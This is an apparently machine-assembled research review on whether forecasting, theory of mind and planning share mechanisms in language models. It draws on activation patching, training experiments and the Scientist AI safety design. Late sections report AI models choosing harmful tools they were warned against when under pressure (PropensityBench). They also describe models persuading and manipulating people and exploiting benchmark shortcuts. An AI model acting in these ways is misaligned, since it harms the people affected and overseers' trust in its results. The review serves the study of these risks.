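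The mechanism resembles a library catalogue, which stores a shelf number instead of the book. As the model reads, it labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. It then answers a question in two steps:

1. *Binding lookback.* The model uses the labels of the character and the object to find the label of the drink that belongs with them, such as "second drink".
2. *Answer lookback.* It uses that label to find the drink itself, "coffee".

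The main evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another and see how the answer changes. In one example, the answer in the original story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In another story with different drinks, the answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. When researchers copied activity from the tea story into the original story at a late layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, the answer changed to "tea". When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", the first drink in the original story.

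"Beer" is the wrong answer in both runs. It is the first drink in the original story, so the copied activity must have carried the label "first drink" rather than the word "tea". This happened consistently in the 80 cases tested. General damage to the network might have caused errors, but it would not have caused this one so reliably.

A third process, the visibility lookback, handles statements such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model marks who can see whom, then uses the mark to retrieve information about the observed character and add it to what the observer knows. When the researchers copied in the model's activity from a story where one character could see the other, its answers changed from "unknown" to the correct drink. They are less sure what information the lookback retrieves, because they could not distinguish all the possibilities using stories with two characters.

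Much of this machinery is not specific to minds. Of the three lookbacks, only the visibility lookback deals directly with what a character can know. The idea of order labels comes from earlier work on how models connect things with their properties, and Prakash and colleagues expect lookbacks to be useful for many kinds of reasoning about a text. A model could use the same process to remember which block is on which. This overlap would explain why Tsvilodub and colleagues' ablations damaged both entity tracking and theory of mind.

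The stories were simple and stated outright who could see whom, which a reader has to work out in many real situations. The experiments also used only examples that the models answered correctly. The mechanism follows information through a text and doesn't infer a goal from someone's actions, so it is closer to Gurney and Marsella's account of belief inference than to inverse planning.

### Planning ahead in text

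Research on planning inside language models has mostly used rhymes. In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". The question is whether the model selected "rabbit" before it began the second line or only when it reached the end.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how the original researchers tested this. They found features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to single concepts, for possible rhyme words active at the line break. When they suppressed these features and activated the feature for another word, the model used that word in its new line in 70% of 25 poems. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

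*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning that a model does not write out. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Predicting a future word from a model's activity is not enough to meet either condition. Hanna and Ameisen point out that future words would be easy to predict for a model that always outputs the same word, which requires no planning. The second condition excludes cases such as "The capital of Texas is Austin", where a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas" but would probably write "is" anyway.

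Researchers tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is...", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". The largest model they analysed internally, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely. Amplifying those features fivefold in cases the models had got wrong made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed on their own.

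The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger ones towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the models normally rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the models did not adapt the words before the rhyme to prepare for it, since they were equally likely to produce the new rhyme whether they continued from the steered line or the original one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of one mechanism for all planning, because they first learn to plan where planning is common and useful.

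If models use separate mechanisms for different kinds of planning, a localiser made from block problems might miss the units they use to plan a rhyme, an argument or a forecast. A link between theory of mind and one kind of planning might then not hold for other kinds. The largest model in this part of the study had only 14 billion parameters, and larger models may have more unified mechanisms.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model can contain information about a coming rhyme without using it. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity, to predict the rhyme from activity at the line break. The probes worked in the largest model of each of three families, Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3. The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed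 the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

Other evidence also points to differences between model families. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after a line ending in such a word, while a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active there. Model size matters too. In the small Gemma and Llama models that Jacopin studied, interventions had no effect at the line break and worked only at the last position before the rhyme word, where little is left to plan.

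Choosing a rhyme is also a limited form of planning. It requires a target and words that lead to it, but not a comparison of the consequences of different actions. Networks trained to play games are closer parallels to the block problems. Ma and Rui cite work by Jenner and colleagues that found learned look-ahead in a chess network. Jacopin cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on planning in a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. These networks show that training can produce internal planning, but each was trained on a single game, so they cannot show whether a language model would use the same process to predict people or elections.

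### What forecasting models know but don't say

Research on forecasting has focused on how confident a model is in its answer rather than how it represents the events. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to forecast. The model reads news articles, gives a short answer to a question about the future, and states the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe to estimate from the model's internal activity how likely the answer is to be right.

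The model was overconfident. When it gave a probability of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. Its stated probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by 9.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for the probe. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the probe and the model each gave the right answer the higher probability about 76% of the time. For this model, simply correcting 0.93 to 0.70 might have achieved much of the same improvement.

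For another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe did separate right from wrong answers better than the model's stated probabilities, scoring 78% against 69%. The advantage remained after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed a probability. This is better evidence that a model can contain information about its forecasts that doesn't appear in its output.

The researchers also checked whether the model's written reasoning reflected the evidence it had used. They removed one news article at a time and looked at 460 cases in which the forecast then moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of them (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. However, they measured changes in reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss an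 important change of a few words. Each forecast was also an average of only three runs, so some of the forecast changes may have been noise.

A larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, formed much of its forecast before writing any reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. So if the model simulates how events might unfold, it must do most of this inside the network before it writes anything.

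The 8-billion-parameter model may not need to simulate much to forecast. It was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't, so part of its skill seems to be finding the right candidate in a text. It might do this with the same sort of lookup used for the belief stories, which researchers could test by patching. If so, forecasting and theory of mind would share a mechanism for retrieving information from text, which is far less than a shared model of how the world works.

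### Why shared units do not prove a shared algorithm

Suppose two localisers, one for planning and one for theory of mind, each select 1,000 of a network's 100,000 units. They would share about 10 units by chance. An overlap of 300 would be far too large for chance, but it could still have several explanations.

The shared units might support a step that both tasks need, such as reading names or looking up who has what. Two different algorithms can use the same lookup. Individual units can also contribute to unrelated computations. Hanna and Ameisen note that raw activity inside these networks often mixes several concepts, which is why they break it down into features before looking for plans. Zeroing a mixed unit could harm both planning and theory of mind even if the two had nothing else in common.

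The ablation itself can also give misleading results. If a unit's activity normally stays close to 5, setting it to zero gives later layers an unusual input, which may cause errors even on tasks that don't depend on what the unit represents. Replacing the activity with its average value would disturb the network less. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that there are alternatives to zeroing and that ablation gives only a coarse picture.

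A lack of overlap wouldn't be conclusive either, because a network can carry out the same kind of process in different places. Jacopin compared rhyming with recalling facts, such as a country's capital. In both tasks, the model selected an answer early, and attention heads (components that move information between words) carried it forward without later correction. Yet none of the heads that repeatedly mattered for rhymes was among the ten most important for facts. These results come from small models and few prompts, but they show that the same pattern can occur in tasks that rely on different heads.

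Patching between tasks would be a better test of a shared algorithm. Researchers could copy the label "first drink" from a belief story into a block problem where the right answer is the second block. If both tasks use the same labels, the model should name the first block. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that specific error.

A similar experiment could test inverse planning, using the earlier example of the woman who walks past the near café. Researchers would first find the activity that represents the effort of turning back when the model plans its own route. They would then increase that activity while the model infers where the woman is going. If the model uses its own planning process to infer her goal, it should assign a higher probability to her wanting the far café. If its own plans change but this inference stays the same, it probably infers other people's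 goals in some other way.

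## Training experiments

Training experiments test whether practice at one task improves another. Patching cannot show this, though it can show that two tasks use the same labels. Researchers train one model on one capability and measure the others before and after. The model's size, developer and release date stay the same, so they cannot explain a change in its scores, whereas they can explain differences in scores between models.

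Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores each one, usually 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual comparison is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct answers.

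### Theory of mind: high scores without transfer

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. HiToM has stories about people moving objects between rooms, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has false-belief stories designed to be hard for language models. Sarangi and Salam trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of these datasets, then tested every copy on OpenToM, a fourth dataset they had kept out of training.

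The copies did very well on the kinds of question they were trained on. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on new FANToM questions from 27% to 91.5%, and training on HiToM raised HiToM accuracy from 44% to 83%. But on OpenToM the seven copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step. Even changing the question format removed the benefit. The copy trained only on FANToM scored 40.9% when it had to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model.

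A first-order question is about what someone believes, a second-order question is about what one person thinks another believes, and higher orders add further layers. After training on only orders one to three of HiToM, the model scored 94.2% on fourth-order questions, up from 34.2%, but only 73.3% on first-order questions. More layers should make a question harder for a model that follows the beliefs, so Sarangi and Salam suspected that this model was exploiting a pattern in HiToM's story templates.

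In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in HiToM that would explain this. Suppose the question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. The answer is nearly always where the beans were when Nathan left, so a model can ignore Emma and Jack. This rule gives the right answer to 95% of all HiToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

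Zhong and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in eight theory-of-mind datasets. They gave a language model a sample of questions with their answers and asked it to propose simple rules. They turned each rule into a short program, ran it on other questions, and counted it as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, gave away the answer. Four datasets failed the audit, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. In one type of FANToM question, for example, an option containing the words "does not provide" was always wrong.

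### Training without the shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on datasets that had passed the audit. In one experiment, they trained it only on first-order questions from OpenToM, and its accuracy on second-order questions rose from 45.67% to 74.33%.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same first-order questions achieved about two-thirds of that gain without reinforcement learning, raising the second-order score to 65.33%. It trained the model to give only the right answers, without written reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model getting used to OpenToM's stories and questions. Before training, when asked whether an object was still in its original place, the model was right about half the time, as it would be by guessing.

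Written reasoning seems to matter for the rest. When the model trained on all kinds of OpenToM question, reinforcement learning with written reasoning brought its accuracy to 89.1%. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached 78.7%, below the 83.1% from supervised fine-tuning.

OpenToM might still contain shortcuts that the audit missed. To check, Zhong and colleagues made small changes to the stories that reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised fine-tuning. These figures give a lower limit on how many of the stories that the model originally got right it also got right after the change. For reinforcement learning, the limit is

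(0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891 = 0.79

and for supervised fine-tuning it is 0.59. A model that ignored the changed words would have repeated its old answers and got these stories wrong. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model rely more on the parts of the story that determine the answer.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The gain of almost 29 points comes from harder questions about the same kind of story, while Sarangi and Salam's OpenToM result, which showed no gain, comes from a different dataset. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that removing shortcuts increased the gain. The table compares similar tests from the two studies. All the results are for reinforcement learning with written reasoning.

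| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same dataset, deeper questions* | | | | |
| Sarangi and Salam | HiToM, orders 1 to 3 | HiToM, order 4 | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM, order 1 | OpenToM, order 2 | 45.7% | 74.3% |
| *Different dataset* | | | | |
| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM | OpenToM | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM | HiToM | 44.4% | 37.1% |
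| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | HiToM | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO (conversations) | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |

Both studies found large gains on deeper questions from the same dataset. Zhong and colleagues found a gain of only 2.9 points on a different dataset without known shortcuts. Sarangi and Salam's best copy gained 2.6 points on OpenToM, which is too little to reliably distinguish from chance on a test of about 600 questions. The gain on ExploreToM was 9 points, but that dataset failed the audit. Two simple rules, one of which is to name the container mentioned last, are enough to get 87% of its questions right, so a higher score there is weak evidence of better theory of mind.

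A small gain may also come just from a habit of reasoning before answering. On FANToM's list questions, Sarangi and Salam's untrained model scored 29.6% when it answered normally and 43.0% when told to reason step by step. Therefore, a fair comparison has to let the untrained model reason too.

Shortcuts explain part of the difference. Both studies trained on ExploreToM, tested on HiToM, and found a drop of seven or eight points. They used different versions of reinforcement learning, so the training method is unlikely to be the cause. When Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM instead, scores on other datasets rose. But they also changed the test datasets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Testing the ExploreToM-trained model on ToMATO as well would isolate it.

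Together, the studies suggest that training on clean data can teach a model of this size to handle more deeply nested beliefs in familiar kinds of story. The evidence that it improves theory of mind in general is much weaker. If training for one theory-of-mind test barely improves results on another, it seems unlikely to improve planning or forecasting much, at least in models this small.

### Reasoning training and robustness

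Developers now train most leading models to reason at length, mainly on mathematics and programming. If the general-ability explanation is right, this training should also improve theory of mind. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), it mostly helps models to give right answers more reliably on problems they could already solve sometimes, and does not create new forms of theory of mind.

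The main comparison is between Anthropic's Claude with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off. Both versions answered every Sally-and-Anne question correctly. The researchers also wrote 14 prompts that make small changes to familiar stories. On these, Claude averaged 71% of the available points with reasoning and 50% without.

In another example, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. It could evidently work out the answer, because when the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and said that Jake had put the toys there himself.

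Comparing Claude with its reasoning on and off is not a training experiment, because its training is the same in both cases. De Haan and colleagues say they cannot quantify the effect. They suggest comparing a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, giving each many attempts at every question. If the original model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 tries. Training that raised the chance per try from 20% to 90% would therefore make the model more reliable without giving it a new ability. However, this method works badly for yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses will also almost always be right at least once in 20 tries.

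Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues take from an earlier study complicate their argument. The benchmark includes stories in which a character's belief is false and others in which it is true. When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned for longer, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average remained at 64%. The extra reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to assume that a belief was false, rather than more reliable. OpenAI's o1 did not show this pattern. With more reasoning, its accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49%, still well below the 80.5% of GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. A test with only false-belief stories would hide a bias toward judging beliefs false, as it would the wording effect that Trott and colleagues found.

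### Forecasting: better calibration or better reasoning?

Training on forecasting can help a model get more answers right, or it can make the model better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities more closely match how often it is right. Only the first would suggest that the model had become better at working out what will happen.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 forecasting questions, a dataset called OpenForesight. A typical question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. They trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to answer with a name or phrase and a probability, q, that the answer is right. If the answer was right, the reward was

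1 + (1 − (1 − q)²)

and if it was wrong, the reward was −q². Without the extra 1 for a right answer, a correct guess made with a probability of 0.1 would earn only 0.19. Under that reward, the model gave up and answered "Unknown" on about 40% of questions. Adding the 1 raised the reward for the same guess to 1.19, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

Shortcuts were a problem here too, because more than 40% of the questions first chosen for the dataset contained the answer in their text. Training on questions that still had these leaks made the model worse at forecasting. The model improved more with 10,000 fully filtered questions than with 30,000 filtered only for leaks.

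The trained model forecast more accurately and was better calibrated on questions from news outlets that had not supplied its training data. Its calibration also improved on three benchmarks whose questions aren't about the future: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). On these benchmarks the model states how likely its answer is to be right, which is a simple form of self-prediction. Training on forecasting can therefore improve at least this kind of self-prediction.

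But even within forecasting, gains on one type of question did not always carry over to another. In a smaller experiment, training on open-ended questions alone raised accuracy on those questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but did not help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training only on yes-or-no questions helped little with open-ended ones. Chandak and colleagues therefore used both kinds in the final training.

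They also checked whether the model's forecasts were logically consistent. In the detailed results, violations across ten checks fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although the main text gives much larger improvements of 44% and 19%. On the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, violations rose by 46% and 37%, so better calibration evidently did not require more coherent forecasts.

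### What carries over when a model learns to judge its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the two kinds of transfer separately. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. They gave another the same reward minus a penalty based on the squared error of its stated confidence. The table shows each version's average results on six other tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

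| Model | Answers correct | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Chance of being more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Rewarded for correct answers and accurate confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

Both kinds of training raised accuracy on HotpotQA itself from about 40% to more than 60%, but accuracy on the other tests improved very little. Calibration transferred much better, and the gap between confidence and accuracy fell by almost half.

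Lowering every stated confidence by the same amount could also narrow that gap, as it could have for the overconfident forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied. But it would not change the last column, where the rise from 54% to 68% shows that the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even on subjects it had not practised.

Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons for this transfer. One is that the same network solves the problem and judges the solution, so it can use information from the attempt when judging. That would be a shared mechanism, but it would link a model's answers to its confidence in them, not forecasting to theory of mind or planning.

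The difference between the two kinds of transfer matters for any test of links between capabilities. Suppose a model gets 60% of belief stories right and always states a confidence of 0.95. Its Brier score is about 0.36. If forecasting practice teaches it to state 0.6 instead, its score improves to 0.24, even though it gets no more stories right. A researcher who looked only at Brier scores would conclude that forecasting practice had improved theory of mind. Researchers can avoid this mistake by also reporting the percentage of right answers.

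### Learning to search before forecasting

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to gather its own evidence before forecasting. They used 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and a Qwen3.5 model that activates 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. For each question, the model could search the web, read pages and look up data for up to ten turns. Filters blocked anything published after the forecast date, and the model could not see the market price.

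On 265 new questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 using the same tools. Lower scores are better, and a model that declined to answer a question was given 0.25 for it. The researchers say the trained model beat every leading model they tested, but a difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is effectively a tie. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model, and the market's traders scored 0.189. The questions were harder than average because the researchers had left out those on which the market was nearly certain, but the result is still weak evidence that the model can predict events.

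Calibration improved more clearly, as it did in the other studies. The average gap between the model's probabilities and what happened fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The share of questions it answered rose from 79% to almost 100%.

This experiment comes closest to training forecasting and planning together, because the model has to choose a series of actions to help it forecast. After training, its search attempts fell from 3.8 per question to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as better discipline in handling evidence. The model may have learned to choose more useful searches, or it may have learned only that retrying a failed search rarely works with these filters. A test with different tools could distinguish between these explanations. The persuasion game that was difficult for o3 would be a harder test, since the model would have to find out what another party knows before acting.

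### Training on planning and games

None of these experiments trained a model on planning problems. The closest precedent is Logic-RL, in which Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial logic puzzles and found that they also improved on mathematics tests. Sarangi and Salam cite this result as a reason to hope that training would generalise. But both kinds of task involve formal reasoning, so it is only weak evidence that practice at planning would help a model track people's beliefs or forecast elections.

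Planning suits training with checkable rewards because a program can check any plan, as in PlanBench. But shortcuts could undermine this training too. If the program accepts any valid plan in block-stacking problems, a model can earn the full reward by always putting every block on the table first, without comparing the consequences of different actions. Rewarding only the shortest plans and mixing several kinds of problem would make this shortcut less useful.

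Training a model to play games against a capable opponent would give it practice at both planning and predicting another player. If the model then did better on belief questions, either kind of practice could be responsible. Researchers could separate the two effects by also training a copy of the model on a single-player puzzle with a similar number of moves.

### Which combinations researchers have measured

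The table covers the training experiments described above and the self-prediction study by Binder and colleagues. "Empty" means none of these studies reports such a test among its main results.

| Trained capability | Tested on forecasting | Tested on theory of mind | Tested on planning | Tested on self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Measured: better on new questions, but little transfer between question formats | Empty | Empty | Measured: better calibrated confidence on three general benchmarks |
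| Theory of mind | Empty | Measured: large gains on similar stories, small or no gains on datasets without known shortcuts | Empty | Empty |
| Planning | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Self-prediction | Empty | Empty | Empty | Measured: confidence improves on new subjects, but predicting one's own answers did not help with related tasks |

The table has no results for transfer between forecasting, theory of mind and planning in any of the six directions. The only measured link between different capabilities is from forecasting to self-prediction, and it concerns calibration.

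To fill the empty cells, researchers could take four copies of one model and train one each on forecasting, theory of mind and planning, and the fourth on something unrelated, such as chemistry problems, with the same amount of written reasoning. They would then test every copy on all three capabilities. The fourth copy's gains would show how much this kind of training helps regardless of subject. If planning practice raised the theory-of-mind score by 6 points and chemistry practice raised it by 5, only 1 point could be specific to planning.

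Researchers would need about 4,200 test questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two copies that each get about 60% right. They would need fewer if they compared the copies question by question. They should also repeat each training run, since two runs on the same data can give different results.

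## What this means for building and evaluating single capabilities

None of the training experiments tested whether practice at forecasting improves planning or theory of mind. A developer who wants to build a strong forecaster that cannot plan or infer what others think therefore has little direct evidence to go on. Scientist AI, a design for a forecaster with no goals of its own, solves only part of the problem of building such a system.

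### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that estimates probabilities and takes no other actions. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, affordances (actions it can take) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI should have a lot of intelligence, few affordances and no goals. A program that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no goal in this sense, whereas a chess program does because it prefers winning to losing.

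Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the central component, the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true in a given context. Two features of its training should keep it from acquiring goals:

- *Contextualisation* turns most of the training text into records of who claimed what. In an example from Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat would teach the system about the people making them, without making it repeat the claim.
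- *Consequence-invariance* means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. This rules out training on users' approval. LawZero, the organisation building the system, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training models to please gives them unintended goals.

The Predictor could also check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chance of harm, p, with and without the patch. In the 2026 design, ordinary code would then compare the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), and block the patch if it raised them by more than a set limit. If the patch raises the chance of harm from 1% to 5%, the log-odds rise by about 1.65, so a limit of 1 would block it.

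Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm despite this check. To cause such harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't push it to do that. For example, if harm required 20 separate underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a single blind spot could cause all 20 errors, so the argument depends on training not favouring such blind spots.

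The proof is about a design, not a working system. The paper sets requirements for contextualisation but gives no algorithm for it. According to LawZero, the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents built on the Predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents.

### Can a good forecaster be a bad planner?

Scientist AI would have theory of mind and knowledge of planning. Bengio and colleagues expect an honest Predictor to model other agents' plans and deceptions, because it has to forecast what they will do. The 2025 proposal also requires any system checking an agent to be at least as capable as the agent. A checker that did not understand manipulation could hardly warn about it. The design separates forecasting from having goals, but not from the ability to plan.

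Even so, a system may forecast well but plan poorly, because knowing where each action leads is not enough to find a good plan quickly. Suppose a forecaster can estimate how likely any sequence of actions is to reach a goal. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, a user who wants the best plan has to get estimates for 100,000 sequences. With ten steps, the number is ten billion. Bengio and colleagues use the game of Go as an example. Its rules fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network.

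The user could instead ask which action an expert would take next. That requires only ten questions per step, or 50 for five steps. A simple program could carry out the most likely action and then ask again. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that this would turn Scientist AI into an agent. The shortcut works if the forecaster can predict experts, which is much like planning, because someone who can reliably forecast a chess grandmaster's next move can also play like one.

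How much forecasting depends on theory of mind and planning varies with the question. A rainfall forecast requires neither, but many forecasting questions concern what people will decide, such as whether they will protest or whom they will appoint. Past frequencies help answer these questions. Suppose 8 of 100 ministers will resign this year. A forecaster who gives every minister a probability of 0.08 gets an expected Brier score of 0.074, where lower is better. Another forecaster, who understands the ministers' motives, identifies 20 with a 0.3 chance of resigning and 80 with a 0.025 chance, and gets an expected score of 0.062. The difference is small, but only the second forecaster can say which ministers are more likely to resign.

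This makes it difficult to limit what users can ask. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of Scientist AI could refuse questions about how agents behave. That would block the shortcut of asking what an expert would do, but a strict rule would also exclude questions about elections and resignations.

Even a forecaster without goals can influence events. If a bank's customers trust its forecasts, forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run may cause one, while forecasting a 10% chance may keep them calm. Either forecast could be accurate, so choosing between them would mean choosing what happens. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training the system on hypothetical questions of the form "how likely would this event be if you answered 0.9?". If several answers would prove accurate, the system would choose without regard to their consequences, for example by picking the one that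 commits to the least about the future. They say judging such hypothetical cases accurately is still an open problem.

### Being able and being inclined

A model may be able to plan a deception without being inclined to carry one out. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested inclination by giving models a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful. The researchers told the models that either tool would achieve the goal but explicitly warned them against the harmful one. Calls to the safe tool returned errors, and the researchers added pressure such as deadlines or scarce resources. Both tools were easy to use, so the choice between them depended little on skill.

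Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% for choosing harmful tools. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the tools' names sounded harmful but 59.3% when they sounded harmless, although the warnings and the tools' functions were the same. A good result on one version of such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well when the danger is less obvious.

General capability was largely unrelated to these inclinations, so it is a poor guide to how a model will use its abilities. The experiment was limited, however, because the safe tool never worked and a model could finish the task only by doing harm. Real tasks often leave other options, such as asking a person for help.

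### Limiting theory of mind

Some developers may want a capable model with limited theory of mind. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes the risks they might want to reduce. Language models can already infer a writer's age or education level from ordinary text. With better theory of mind, they might also infer beliefs and weaknesses, which would make fraud and targeted misinformation easier. Models could also exploit one another or collude.

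Nguyen suggests several ways to reduce these risks while keeping useful theory of mind, including unlearning and activation engineering. Unlearning trains a model to lose a particular ability or piece of knowledge, and activation engineering changes the model's internal activity as it runs. Nguyen gives no evidence that either makes a model less manipulative, but cites experiments in which researchers changed models' answers to false-belief questions by altering their internal representations of belief. Such interventions might make a model fail a story test without changing how it behaves in conversation.

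Removing theory of mind from a model would probably be difficult. In the models that Prakash and colleagues studied, much of the mechanism for answering belief questions was a general one for looking up information in a text, so removing it would probably damage reading as well. The process for tracking who can see whom is a narrower target. But in the training experiments, learning to answer questions about one set of belief stories helped little with other sets, and unlearning might be just as narrow. A model that could no longer answer belief questions about one set of stories might still be able to detect that a customer has misunderstood a contract.

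Removing theory of mind from a model might not remove its ability to persuade, since o3 persuaded human targets in MindGames while asking them almost nothing about themselves. Removing it would also make the model less useful, for example as a tutor, which has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood.

Restricting what a model knows about its users may be easier. o3 won more often when it could see people's opinions, so a developer could withhold such information from a model that doesn't need it. The restriction is incomplete because the model may still be able to ask for it.

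If a developer tries to remove theory of mind, the paired stories about outdated beliefs and outdated maps could test whether the removal worked. A large drop in scores on the belief stories alone would suggest that it did, while an equal drop on both would suggest damage to the model's ability to follow stories. The developer should then test persuasion directly and check whether a little retraining restores theory of mind.

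### When one test can stand in for another

Direct tests of persuasion or long-term planning are expensive, but using a cheaper test as a proxy can leave much of the variation in their scores unexplained. For example, if scores on a short story test correlate at 0.8 with scores in a long persuasion game, the story test accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the variance in game scores and leaves 36% unexplained.

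If game scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions from the story test will have errors with a standard deviation of 10 × sqrt(0.36), or 6 points. A model with a predicted score of 70 has about a 95% chance of scoring between 58 and 82. If the developer considers any score above 75 dangerous, this model still has about a one-in-five chance of scoring above that limit.

The proxy is worse at finding the most capable models. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, only about 56% of the models in the top tenth on the game will also be in the top tenth on the story test. A developer who ran the game only on models in the top tenth on the story test would miss the other 44% of the game's top models.

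A correlation of 0.8 across all models also shrinks when the models are more alike. If a group of leading models varies half as much on the story test, but the errors stay the same size, the correlation within that group falls to

(0.8 × 0.5) / sqrt(0.36 + 0.8² × 0.5²) = 0.55
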